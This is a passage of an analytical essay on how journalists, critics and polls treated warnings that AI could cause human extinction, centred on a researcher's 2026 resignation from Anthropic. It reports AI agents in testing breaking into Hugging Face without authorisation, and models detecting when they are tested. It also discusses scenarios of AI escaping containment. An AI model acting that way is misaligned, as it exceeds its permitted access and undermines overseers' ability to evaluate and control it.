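A minister's report came after Hawking's remark, but the chronology does not show that the remark caused it. An official who was already worried might cite Hawking because everyone knew who he was. The absence of AI experts also needs explaining, since Hinton, Russell and several former presidents of the AAAI had signed the open letter of January 2015. Unlike Hawking, the letter did not mention extinction. Ball, who thinks the warning is wrong, recalls the "guru-like gravitas" with which people received Hawking's prophecies.

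In a later lecture, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos moved from individual speakers to the social groups that give "AI" and "existential risk" their meaning. The lecture draws on a sociological tradition which holds that different groups can see different things in the same technology. On that view, replacing Hawking with a computer scientist would not settle what the risk is, because computer scientists are a social group too.

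Still, the study of 2014 to 2018 suggests a rough test. If the warning was credible because of people who did not understand AI, it should have lost credibility when journalists turned to people who did.

### Geoffrey Hinton changes his mind

Warnings of AI catastrophe gained standing in the press when Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks of AI. He told *The New York Times* that he had thought general AI was decades away and now expected it sooner (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). Journalists had long called him the "godfather of AI", and he later won a Nobel prize for the work that earned him the name. Neural networks were his own field, so he could not be dismissed as an expert speaking outside his expertise. He was also warning about his own life's work, which made it hard to see what he stood to gain.

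Hinton had changed his mind about less than it seemed, though the press could present this as a conversion. In 2015 he was already "hopeless" about controlling such machines, which he then thought were more than half a century away. In 2023 he revised his estimate of when they would arrive. His knowledge of neural networks was most relevant to that estimate, and less relevant to whether people could keep control or what would happen if they lost it.

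At the end of that month, the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Yann LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not. The statement is 22 words long, so a newspaper could print all of it and spend the rest of the article on the names. The 2015 letter had attracted thousands of signatures by leaving extinction out, but eight years later eminent people were willing to sign a statement that was mainly about it.

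Although Hinton and others grew more alarmed, AI researchers' median estimate of the danger in the AI Impacts surveys was the same in October 2023 as in the summer of 2022. Readers would have overestimated the profession's alarm if they took Hinton's views as typical, and underestimated it if they relied on LeCun's.

### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident became a focusing event, meaning one that makes an audience pay attention to a risk it had ignored. According to Lichtenberg, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and founders of Anthropic, signed an open letter that month asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development.

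On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. In a seven-post thread, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" in a race to self-improving superintelligence. He added that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt".

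Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, sets out Coxon's argument more carefully than most. Coxon, who was leaving the industry altogether, thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. In his account, researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He did not think private companies should make such a decision alone.

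Within hours, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct. He wrote that he personally thought the chance of AI killing all humans was ">10% within the next decade". He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Two other safety researchers at Anthropic, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, supported Coxon's account, which Benton called "broadly accurate".

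Coxon reported what other people believed might happen by 2030, while Hubinger gave his own estimate for a period ending in 2036. People soon conflated the two claims. In the blog post *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) wrote that Hubinger put the chance of extinction at over 10 per cent "this decade", which shortens Hubinger's forecast by about six years.

Coxon's sentence is also testimony about his colleagues' beliefs, and he was well placed to give it because he had worked with them and could report what they said to one another. His three years of pretraining research do not settle whether they were right. Much of the coverage moved from what they believed to whether it was true without noting the difference.

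Broadcasters took up the story at once. Coxon spoke to Anderson Cooper of CNN, and the celebrity news site TMZ covered the interview in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026), telling readers that they didn't need to worry about AI wiping out the world just yet. Coxon also spoke to National Public Radio, in *Former Anthropic researcher outlines threat of AI going rogue* (Pierre, Detrow and Jarenwattananon, 2026). On the BBC's *Newsnight*, Victoria Derbyshire asked Hinton about Hubinger's estimate, and he called it "not unreasonable". Ball reports that she could only answer, "Wow. Oh my god."

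In a longer interview, Coxon made few claims about what he had seen. The headline of *Scoop*, Mills's (2026) article for Axios, calls him a whistleblower, a word that usually means someone who reveals hidden wrongdoing. But Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors. He worried that it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He did report from his own work that models often detect when somebody is testing them. He said this had once been science fiction and was now "just a daily fact of working with these AIs".

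### Why this warning spread further

People close to the technology had given similar warnings before, and some of them were much more senior. Lichtenberg compares how many views their resignation posts received on X.

| Who resigned | Company and date | Views |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours |
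| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | Over 100 million within days |

By 13 September, paddo put Coxon's total at 169 million views. X counts a view when a post appears on a screen, whether or not anyone reads or believes it, but a difference this large needs an explanation.

In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) quotes Kate Devlin, a professor of AI and society at King's College London, as saying that the posts received huge coverage "because these kinds of things always do", since they tap into primal fears. The cases of Leike and Sharma are hard to reconcile with "always".

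*Fortune* published two fuller explanations on 10 September. Lichtenberg thought the argument was not obviously new and pointed to the response, since serving colleagues had backed Coxon and politicians of both parties had reacted within about two days. He also suggested that talk of an AI apocalypse had become more acceptable in public debate. Forlini (2026), the colleague Garfinkle cited on the Hugging Face break-in and on worry about jobs and data centres, wrote the other article, *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*. She called the break-in a tangible example of AI doing something that would be a crime if a person did it, and also credited Coxon's confident tone and Hubinger's quick agreement.

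The timing counts against politics as the original cause. Mills reported over 115 million views by the evening of 9 September, the day before the best-known American reactions made the news. Politicians may have kept the story going, but most of them joined in after it had already found an audience. Hubinger's reply came early enough to matter. Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who said in 2022 that a chatbot was sentient, was also an insider, but Google rejected his claim. In Coxon's case, the head of the relevant team said he was right.

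The break-in may explain part of the difference, because Leike and Sharma both resigned before it. But it cannot explain the whole difference, since the open letter with 1,100 signatures came after the break-in and politicians did not respond to the letter in the same way. The wording probably mattered too. Lichtenberg calls Leike's post "nearly identical" to Coxon's, which seems wrong. Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and Sharma wrote that "the world is in peril". Coxon said that AI could kill everyone, named the people who believed it and gave a date. With so few cases, nobody can say how much each of these differences contributed.

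### Does building AI make someone an authority on it?

Ball complained that journalists showed "remarkably" little interest in where these claims came from, and that they assumed that since Coxon and Hubinger made the technology, "surely they know best". Senator Bernie Sanders endorsed such deference, telling *Newsnight* that anyone who ignored such experts would have to be a "moron". *Artificial Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Why We Should Pay Attention* defends heeding Silicon Valley's warnings at more length, and points out that several large companies have publicly said they intend to build superintelligence.

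Written out, the argument for trusting the builders has four premises:

1. They know things about AI that outsiders do not.
2. People who know a technology best are the best judges of what it will do.
3. They believe there is a substantial chance that it will kill everyone.
4. They are sincere.

The conclusion is that everybody else should take the danger seriously.

Ball doubts that Coxon showed any inside knowledge. When CNN asked Coxon how AI might cause extinction, he pointed to the hacking incident, which had been in the news for weeks. Ball thought he could have made up the same story himself. Forlini, who was more sympathetic, also wanted documents, names or examples, and the journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting". These are fair criticisms of Coxon's interviews, but they apply less well to Hubinger, who said that his company had no plan for aligning superintelligence.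 He was describing the state of his own work, which few people could have known better.

Ball and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, focus mainly on who is qualified to judge AI's consequences. Bender objected to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Ball argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on AI's future. He notes that Hinton's claims about machine consciousness dismay cognitive scientists. He applies the same standard to optimistic forecasts, and says that drug developers despair when Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind predicts the end of all disease within about a decade. In Galanos's terms, AI builders become expanding experts when they talk about biology, war or the mind.

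This is a strong objection to treating "AI expert" as a single qualification, but it does not refute the catastrophe claim, which involves two separate questions. Whether anyone can make a very capable system follow instructions is a technical question that alignment researchers work on every day. Whether a disobedient system could kill everyone depends on weapons, medicine, infrastructure and how governments react. Hubinger has no special authority on these subjects, but neither does Bender, a linguist, or Ball, a science writer, even if they succeed in discrediting the people who build AI as authorities.

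Ball also supports his charge of unreliability by saying that most of the industry's predictions have been wrong. But some experts, including those the Forecasting Research Institute polled in the spring of 2026, seem to have erred in the other direction. A poor record is a reason to be less certain, but not to be reassured.

Ball writes that nobody seemed curious about how Hubinger had arrived at his figure, and that it appeared to come "out of thin air, which is not how probabilities work". This criticism is too strict, because people use probabilities to express degrees of belief as well as frequencies, and Hubinger wrote "I personally think". But other people can't check a personal estimate given without its reasoning, and surveys of AI researchers show how much such numbers depend on the wording of a question. Hubinger, Marks and Benton, who agreed with Coxon, also all worked on safety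 at Anthropic, a job that attracts people who are already worried. Their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than the same answer from three people who had reached it separately.

Many critics suspect that people who warn of AI catastrophe have a commercial motive. Coxon anticipated this objection by telling Mills that he had left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there vested, though he still held some in OpenAI. Ball does not make this objection to either man and thinks both acted in good faith. His argument does not depend on them lying, because sincere people can be wrong.

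The philosopher Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the demand for proof sets the bar too high. He applies a rule from ordinary safety work, that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can ignore it. He thinks even well-qualified commentators on AI forget this. If he is right, the danger would deserve attention even if Hubinger's number were far too high. But the rule needs a minimum level of plausibility, or anyone could claim public attention by imagining a large enough disaster. Most people will rely on somebody they trust to tell them whether a danger meets that minimum, so Price's rule still requires trust, though less of it.

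### How journalists described the speakers

How journalists introduce a speaker partly determines how much authority he has. NPR, TMZ and The Next Web called Coxon a "researcher" in their headlines, as did PBS News in *AI researcher warns companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026). None of these headlines mentioned that he had been at Anthropic for four months, or that he had worked on making models more capable rather than safer. In the Scripps News article *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Brown (2026) attributed the claim to "people in the artificial intelligence industry", which readers could take as a credential or as a warning about motive.

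Critics emphasized other facts about Coxon. Ball called him a "junior researcher" and a foot soldier. *I don't believe AI will kill us all* (Tenbarge, 2026) said he had reportedly been at Anthropic for about six weeks, "or at most a few months". Both descriptions leave out his earlier time at OpenAI. Each side was doing boundary-work, much as Tyndall did in Victorian London.

The label "doomer" works differently because it describes a person's temperament rather than his evidence. Tenbarge wrote of "doomerism", and Thomas Dietterich had declined a survey in 2023 because he thought it had an "AI-doomer" perspective. But the word does not always signal dismissal, since Lichtenberg also used it in the headline of an article that took the warning seriously. Coxon rejected the label. "The word doom is kind of silly," he told Mills, adding that serious leaders in the industry were on record as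 believing that human extinction was possible.

In 2009 the AAAI panel associated the warning of AI catastrophe with novelists to set it apart from science. In CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"*, Coxon himself brought up science fiction films, saying that the development of AI "doesn't look that different from, say, 'Terminator'". He meant the comparison as an alarm and evidently did not expect it to discredit him.

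Critics also objected to the many reports that said OpenAI's agents had "gone rogue", as though the company had been controlling them competently until then. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell blamed OpenAI for lacking proper security. Brigitte Nerlich, a linguist at Nottingham University, noticed that an outside report on the incident described the agents in office terms, such as coordinators and recruiters, and never presented the company as responsible. Ball adds that staff could have switched the system off at any time "had they been paying attention". His qualification concedes something to those who warn of catastrophe, since one of their fears is that people will stop paying attention.

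It is harder to say how typical this was. Ball's complaint about the coverage is an impression, and he gives no count of articles. The preprint in defence of Silicon Valley's warnings gives nearly the opposite impression, that public discussion of AI rarely concerns existential threats at all. Both could be right, if such stories are uncommon but credulous when they appear. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), however, observe in *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* that criticism of the idea appears particularly in popular media, from scholars such as Timnit Gebru. Within five weeks of Coxon's resignation, Forlini, Tenbarge, Ball, Marcus and Serazio had all published objections, three of them in magazines with large readerships. More of the resistance to the claim came in opinion columns than in the interviews that reached people first.

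### Did coverage lead public opinion or follow it?

Polls from before September 2026 do not show much less concern about AI, which suggests that newspapers and broadcasters did not persuade the public that month. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes a survey of 1,770 American adults that YouGov conducted for Yahoo in October 2025, eleven months before Coxon's thread. In that survey, 53 per cent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63 per cent thought it likely that people would lose control of it.

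In February, roughly two-thirds of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly (Pew Research Center, 2026). YouGov (2026) also polled Americans on the pace of AI in May. In a later poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, most said AI was developing too fast (Labow, 2026). That poll ran from 24 to 28 September, after more than two weeks of coverage, and had a margin of error of 2.9 points.

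| Pollster and date | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 17–23 February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| YouGov, 9–11 May 2026 | 71% | Not given | 2% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% |

The share who thought AI was moving too fast was about the same after the coverage as in February, and lower than in May, though the questions were not identical. Pew recorded 16 per cent as "not sure". Excluding them, 75 per cent said "too fast", well above the later figure. So the polls give no sign that Coxon made more people want AI to slow down. A broader measure had hardly moved before he spoke. According to Pew Research Center (2026), 50 per cent of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2025, and 52 per cent a year later.

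These figures are also weaker evidence of concern about catastrophe than they seem. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, interviewed a Minnesota truck driver whose chief worry was losing his job to self-driving lorries. He could call the pace too fast without thinking about extinction. About eight in ten adults did say it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but about as many said the same of protecting workers. Belief in catastrophe also seems to trouble many who profess it very little. In the Yahoo survey, 85 per cent of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

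Polls that mention extinction directly are hard to compare across September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk. That is higher than the previous October's 53 per cent, but "moderate risk" is easier to agree with than "likely". A person who puts the chance at 10 per cent could agree with the first but not the second.

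Agreement between the parties did weaken. In YouGov's poll at the turn of June, 71 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In the later AP-NORC poll the figures were 76 and 54, so the gap had grown from 5 points to 22. Differences between the pollsters and their questions could explain some of that increase, but YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* describes the same pattern over a longer period. Since 2023, the proportion concerned that AI will end humanity has risen from 42 to 61 per cent among liberals and barely changed among conservatives, going from 45 to 44. Press coverage reached both groups, so it cannot easily explain why only liberals became more worried. Cues from party leaders are a likelier cause, since President Trump has opposed slowing AI down.

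Pollsters clearly followed the coverage. On 10 September, two days after Coxon's thread, YouGov (2026) used its daily question to ask Britons whether AI could realistically end all human life. *Will AI harm humans?*, a survey CBS News had released by 18 September, found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people and wanted to slow development rather than stop it. Results like these then became news themselves and gave politicians figures to quote.

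Most likely, much of the public was already uneasy, and Coxon gave journalists an occasion to write about that unease and gave uneasy people a reason to pay attention. Earlier coverage may well have helped create the unease. By October 2025 Americans had heard two and a half years of warnings from Hinton and others, and a poll taken then cannot distinguish views people formed from the news from those they formed by using a chatbot or watching *The Terminator*.

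## The arguments that talk of catastrophe is a distraction or a sales pitch

When Jacob Coxon wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", he was answering a suspicion that critics of the AI industry had voiced since at least 2023. These critics make two objections, often without separating them. The distraction argument is that attention to catastrophe takes attention or resources from harms already occurring. The interest objection is that people should discount the warning because those who give it gain if others believe it. Someone could accept both objections and still think the catastrophe claim is true, but each gives an audience a reason to stop listening and so affects whether the claim is treated as credible.

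### From science fiction to speculative harm

Critics once dismissed warnings of AI catastrophe mainly as science fiction, as the AAAI panel did in 2009 and the think tank behind the Luddite Award did in 2016. BioEdge's *Artificial concerns?* reports that *Nature*'s editors disagreed with the think tank and defended the "legitimate concerns" of Musk and Hawking. In June 2023, *Nature* ran an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

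AI ethics had meanwhile become a research field. Its two largest conferences both began in 2018, according to *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026). The field's most famous paper, published in 2021 by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, likened language models to "stochastic parrots" that produce plausible sentences without knowing what the words refer to. *The left is missing out on AI* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) puts the paper's citations at about 8,000. Researchers in the field had evidence of biased decisions and intrusive surveillance, and could reasonably claim to be the people who studied AI's risks seriously. Some experts were contrasting these risks with superintelligence before ChatGPT came out. *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, an interview study from August 2022, reports a worry that stories about superintelligence might distract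 people from "the pressing issues of the day".

Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, raised both the old objection and the new one when they commented on Geoffrey Hinton's warnings. They asked readers to notice when "sci-fi is dressed up as science", and to attend to risks that are "real and here now". The second objection was harder for Hinton's supporters to answer, because an eminent scientist's endorsement can make an idea respectable but can't make a future harm a present one.

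Each side accused the other of not being serious. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender wrote in *Scientific American* that AI companies justified their posturing with "pseudoscientific research reports". Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, grouped the study of existential risk with religiosity and "intellectual charlatanism". Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, in turn, describe people who dismiss AI ethics as "non-technical" and irrelevant to humanity's long-term future, and Kagan-Kans accused the American left of writing off advanced AI as autocomplete. Amba Kak, who directs the AI Now Institute, told *Nature* that letters from industry leaders were "essentially drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert", which is nearly Gieryn's definition of boundary-work. The editors who quoted her also did boundary-work when they contrasted "fearmongering narratives" with "serious discussion about actual risks".

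### The distraction argument

The argument has three premises:

1. Public attention, research money and lawmakers' time are limited.
2. Talk of catastrophe takes a larger share of them than it deserves.
3. Harms that AI is already doing get less as a result.

It follows that people should talk about catastrophe less.

In a passage that the AI Now Institute reproduces, *Nature*'s editors argued that the idea of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to build one, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. They added that it lets a "homogeneous group" of executives and technologists dominate the discussion while other communities are left out.

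In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay in the magazine *Noema*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued that attention to extinction can draw attention away from other problems. Governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many problems, and people take cues from one another about what to notice. Measures against extinction can also make other harms worse. A ban on publishing AI models openly might hinder a rogue system, but it might also protect monopolies and make AI less transparent. Richards and colleagues objected to making extinction risk from AI a "global priority", though not to research on it, and pointed out that people spend little on deflecting asteroids because an impact is improbable and other problems are more pressing.

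The asteroid comparison shows the weakness in the second premise. The distraction argument depends on whether the warning is true, because nobody can say that a danger gets more attention than it deserves without some view of how likely it is. If Richards and colleagues put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent, the scarcity of attention would be a reason to move more of it towards that danger. They call extinction "extremely unlikely", arguing that a superintelligent AI would depend on people for its electricity and chips, so it would have reason to preserve humanity until mining, shipping and chip-making were all automated, and that each step towards automation would give people a chance to intervene.

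Lennard (2026) applied the argument in an Intercept article, *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, after the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX had called for a slowdown. She declined to guess whether they meant it, but wrote that either way, talk of existential risk was "a highly convenient way" of not addressing known harms, and that it came just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. She was right that even a sincere warning can distract people. But the third premise requires that the warnings reduced concern about those other harms. The AP-NORC poll later that month gives no sign that they did, since protecting workers ranked about level with human control of AI.

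### Do warnings of extinction crowd out other worries?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the third premise with three online experiments in 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI threatening humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms and a third about benefits, while a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that what the groups read would differ only in subject.

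Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table gives the effect of the headlines about existential risk. The figure in brackets is the P value, roughly the chance of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. It is adjusted because Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

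| What participants rated | Earlier study | Study 3 (June) |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing catastrophe, 1–5 | +0.28 in Study 1 (below 0.01) | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harms, 1–5 | +0.18 in Study 1 (below 0.01) | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate harms, 1–10 | +0.36 in Study 2 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harms, 1–10 | −0.42 in Study 2 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

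The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing catastrophe, but did not consistently make them less concerned about anything else. The exception is the fall of 0.42 in Study 2, which just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and is what we would expect if the distraction argument were right. Study 3 deserves more weight here because it had more participants and each of them rated every statement about immediate harms, whereas each participant in Study 2 rated only one, chosen at random. Based on a rough calculation from its unadjusted figures, any real fall in Study 3 was probably smaller than 0.2 points on the ten-point scale.

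The distraction argument is about scarcity, but the experiments used rating scales that did not make participants choose between risks, and a larger sample would not fix that. Someone can give both extinction and biased hiring software a nine, but a legislature that spends its session on one bill can't spend it on another. Participants also read only a few headlines, once, which is very different from following the news for three years. The University of Zurich, whose researchers ran the study, quoted Hoes as saying only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulation.

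It is harder to judge whether talk of catastrophe diverts money from work on present harms. Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, complain that concern with the far future attracts "outsized resources", and cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety. That figure shows that AI safety is well funded, but it is evidence of distraction only if the donors would otherwise have paid for that work. Donors whose main fear is extinction might have spent the money on preventing pandemics instead. The critics have a better case about lawmakers' time, because a legislature has a fixed amount of it.

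Campaigners have their own reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health raise concern about AI in a way that extinction does not. If they are right, talk of extinction has raised less public concern than either its advocates or its critics supposed.

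### The interest objection

Bender wrote in a 2023 post that "when the AI bros scream 'Look a monster!'", people should unmask them, as the detectives do in *Scooby-Doo*. The post, which the *Columbia Journalism Review* quoted, combines the two objections that talk of catastrophe is a distraction and that the people warning of it profit from the warnings.

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, makes the second objection at length for AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on automated decision-making. He begins with the cigarette executives who met in New York in December 1953 and decided to respond to evidence about smoking by asking for more research, a tactic other industries copied. AI executives, he says, have done something new by playing up future dangers, which makes present harms look small and makes the executives seem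 the only people able to control what they have built. His evidence is mostly about timing and conduct. In March 2023, while European politicians were negotiating the AI Act, Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, and none of them observed it. Kayser-Bril does not claim that they conspired, and thinks it more likely that they noticed how well the story worked.

*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, a reply to the 2023 extinction statement, makes a similar point about conduct. It argues that if the signatories thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should shut their data centres at once. But executives who fear this may keep going because they believe a rival would carry on regardless, which is how Coxon explained his colleagues' behaviour. They may hold that belief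 sincerely even though it is convenient for them.

Critics also disagree about what the companies gain. Some say the warnings are hype, because investors will pay more for a technology that sounds powerful enough to end the world. Others say the warnings keep regulators away from present products. A third group suspects regulatory capture, in which an industry gets rules written to suit itself. Bennett wrote in The Conversation in June 2023 that many prominent people who wanted AI regulated had ties to established companies, whose competitors could copy ChatGPT from published research. *Nature*'s editors thought the warnings weakened the case for regulation, while Bennett thought companies might use the warnings to get regulation. Both could be right if companies want strict rules for future models and none for present ones, but in that case a critic should say which rules a company supported.

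The available evidence supports some versions of this argument better than others. Swoboda and colleagues say that technology executives push back against regulation and offer to regulate themselves. This counts against the claim that they seek regulatory capture, but it fits the claim that they want to be left alone. Swoboda and colleagues also cite a whistleblower complaint that OpenAI used restrictive agreements to stop staff from telling regulators about safety risks. A company that profited from fear would have little reason to do this unless it wanted to control which fears the public heard about. Lennard herself noted that AI shares fell in the days around the executives' warnings, which counts against the claim that the warnings were hype.

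The objection also doesn't explain where the warning came from. Turing, Wiener and Good had no AI company to promote. Hinton left Google to speak freely, and Coxon gave up shares in Anthropic, though he kept some in OpenAI. At most, companies amplified a warning that others had given sincerely. The motives of those who stayed at Anthropic are harder to judge. In November 2026 a *Fortune* headline put the average employee's wealth after the company's stock market flotation at over $40 million. An employee with that much at stake who says publicly that the product may kill everyone could be inflating the product's value or putting that value at risk.

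### What a motive can show

A speaker's motives matter most when the audience has only the speaker's word to go on. Suppose a reader thinks there is a one in ten chance that a company has no reliable way to control its best model, and an executive of the company then says it has none. If the executive would say so whether or not it was true, because it impresses investors, the statement is no evidence and the chance remains one in ten. Now suppose the statement comes instead from an engineer who has resigned, and who would be three times as likely to make it if it were true as if it were false. The odds rise from 1:9 to 3:9, which is a chance of one in four.

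A speaker's interest in a claim can therefore make their testimony worthless, but it can't make the claim less likely than it was before they spoke. Even if Kayser-Bril's objection is entirely right, his readers are left with whatever the other evidence supports. The objection is weaker still against an argument or a published experiment, because other people can check those, although a funder's interests may affect which experiments get done.

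The symmetry rule is a bigger problem for the objection, because ignoring everyone with a stake would exclude almost everyone in the debate. Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the *Noema* essay, is a vice president at Google. Nick Clegg was in charge of global affairs at Meta when he told the public to concentrate on AI's current problems. Researchers in AI ethics compete with AI safety researchers for attention and grants. On the other side, one of Swoboda's co-authors works for the Future of Life Institute, and the philosopher Huw Price discloses that he used to be academic director of a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk.

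### How unlikely must a disaster be before people may ignore it?

Price aimed his rule at *Nature*'s editors. It holds that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it needs to be to deserve attention. The 2024 version of his essay uses the space shuttle *Challenger* as an example. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied seals for the booster rockets, warned the day before the launch that the seals might fail in the cold. NASA officials were scornful, Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers, and seven people died. NASA's management had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of disaster, while the agency's engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100.

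Price suggests using commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in ten million flights as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk from a technology that might kill everyone. Even a one in ten million chance of killing eight billion people means 800 expected deaths. He concludes that the burden of proof is unequal, as it is in a criminal court. People who want to dismiss the danger have to be much surer than people who want to investigate it, and he thought *Nature*'s editors could not possibly have the expertise to be that sure.

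The objection that anyone could invoke this rule by imagining a large enough disaster is called Pascal's mugging, after Pascal's argument that the threat of hell makes it rational to believe in God. Richards and colleagues argue mathematically that if extinction is an infinite loss, multiplying that loss by any probability above zero still gives infinity, so extinction outweighs every ordinary problem. They ask why people who accept such reasoning don't bomb data centres. Müller and Spielkamp add that people treat these probabilities as measured frequencies, when they are personal judgements collected in polls.

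Price calls the objection reasonable but answers that people should rely on experts to weed out the silly cases, and that the probabilities experts give for AI are "very far from tiny". The second answer depends on figures that change with the wording of a survey, but it would hold even if they were much too high. If the 5 per cent that AI researchers typically gave is a hundred times too high, the true figure is 1 in 2,000, which is still far above Price's threshold. The figure would fall below the threshold only with something like the millionfold drop that Karger and colleagues found among college graduates.

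Price's rule also does not rely on infinities, so the mathematical form of the objection does not apply to it. But the rule shows only that people should not ignore the danger, not how much time they should spend on it. Richards and colleagues already agree that some research on it is worthwhile. Brookings, a think tank, published a similar view in 2025, that policymakers should spend most of their time on more urgent risks but need to understand the existential one. Price's rule is a good argument against dismissing the warning, but a much weaker one against limiting the time spent on it. The rule is also most persuasive when the precaution requires little sacrifice. Studying a danger requires little, whereas halting a technology could lead to deaths that the technology would have prevented.

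### Which sceptical arguments hold up

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct three arguments that critics make in the popular press, and find that none of them justifies setting the danger aside. They divide the distraction argument into four alleged effects of talk about existential risk: more hype and investment, more influence for executives, public discussion that dwells on the future, and laws that do the same. They ask whether each effect has happened, whether the talk caused it, and whether it would detract from efforts to address present harms. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. They call the argument "largely unsupported", though they accept that some trade-offs are real, since cleaning bias out of training data, for instance, may do nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

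The second argument is that AI is dangerous only because people are careless, ignorant or malicious, so society should work on those failings rather than on superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues agree that this would reduce many serious risks. But if every mistake counts as a human failing, the argument is trivially true and supports no particular action. If only some mistakes count, somebody has to study the catastrophic scenarios to find out which mistakes matter.

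The third argument is that people will have several chances to prevent a catastrophe, for example by not building a superintelligence, by not giving it weapons, or by switching it off. Swoboda and colleagues take seriously the chances that come before a superintelligence exists, and regard the 2023 call for a pause as an attempt to use one. They doubt the later ones, because a system that can plan and persuade better than people could get around them. This reply is less conclusive than it sounds, because they define superintelligence as greatly exceeding people in virtually everything, so almost any safeguard fails by definition. Whether anyone will build such a system remains open.

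Their case against the distraction argument is also partly anecdotal. They cite Google's withdrawal of a faulty image generator as a sign that companies still care about present harms. They show that critics have not established that the distraction occurs, but they do not rule it out.

### Attempts to redraw the line

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 made it harder to sort harms into present and speculative, because AI agents had done something nobody had authorised and there was a victim. Butterick, a lawyer who sues AI companies over copyright, thinks science-fiction scenarios don't help policy. Yet in *Big AI to humanity* (2026), he discusses a newspaper's scenario in which AIs hack their way out of containment and then design a virus, and he calls the hacking plausible and says it is already happening.

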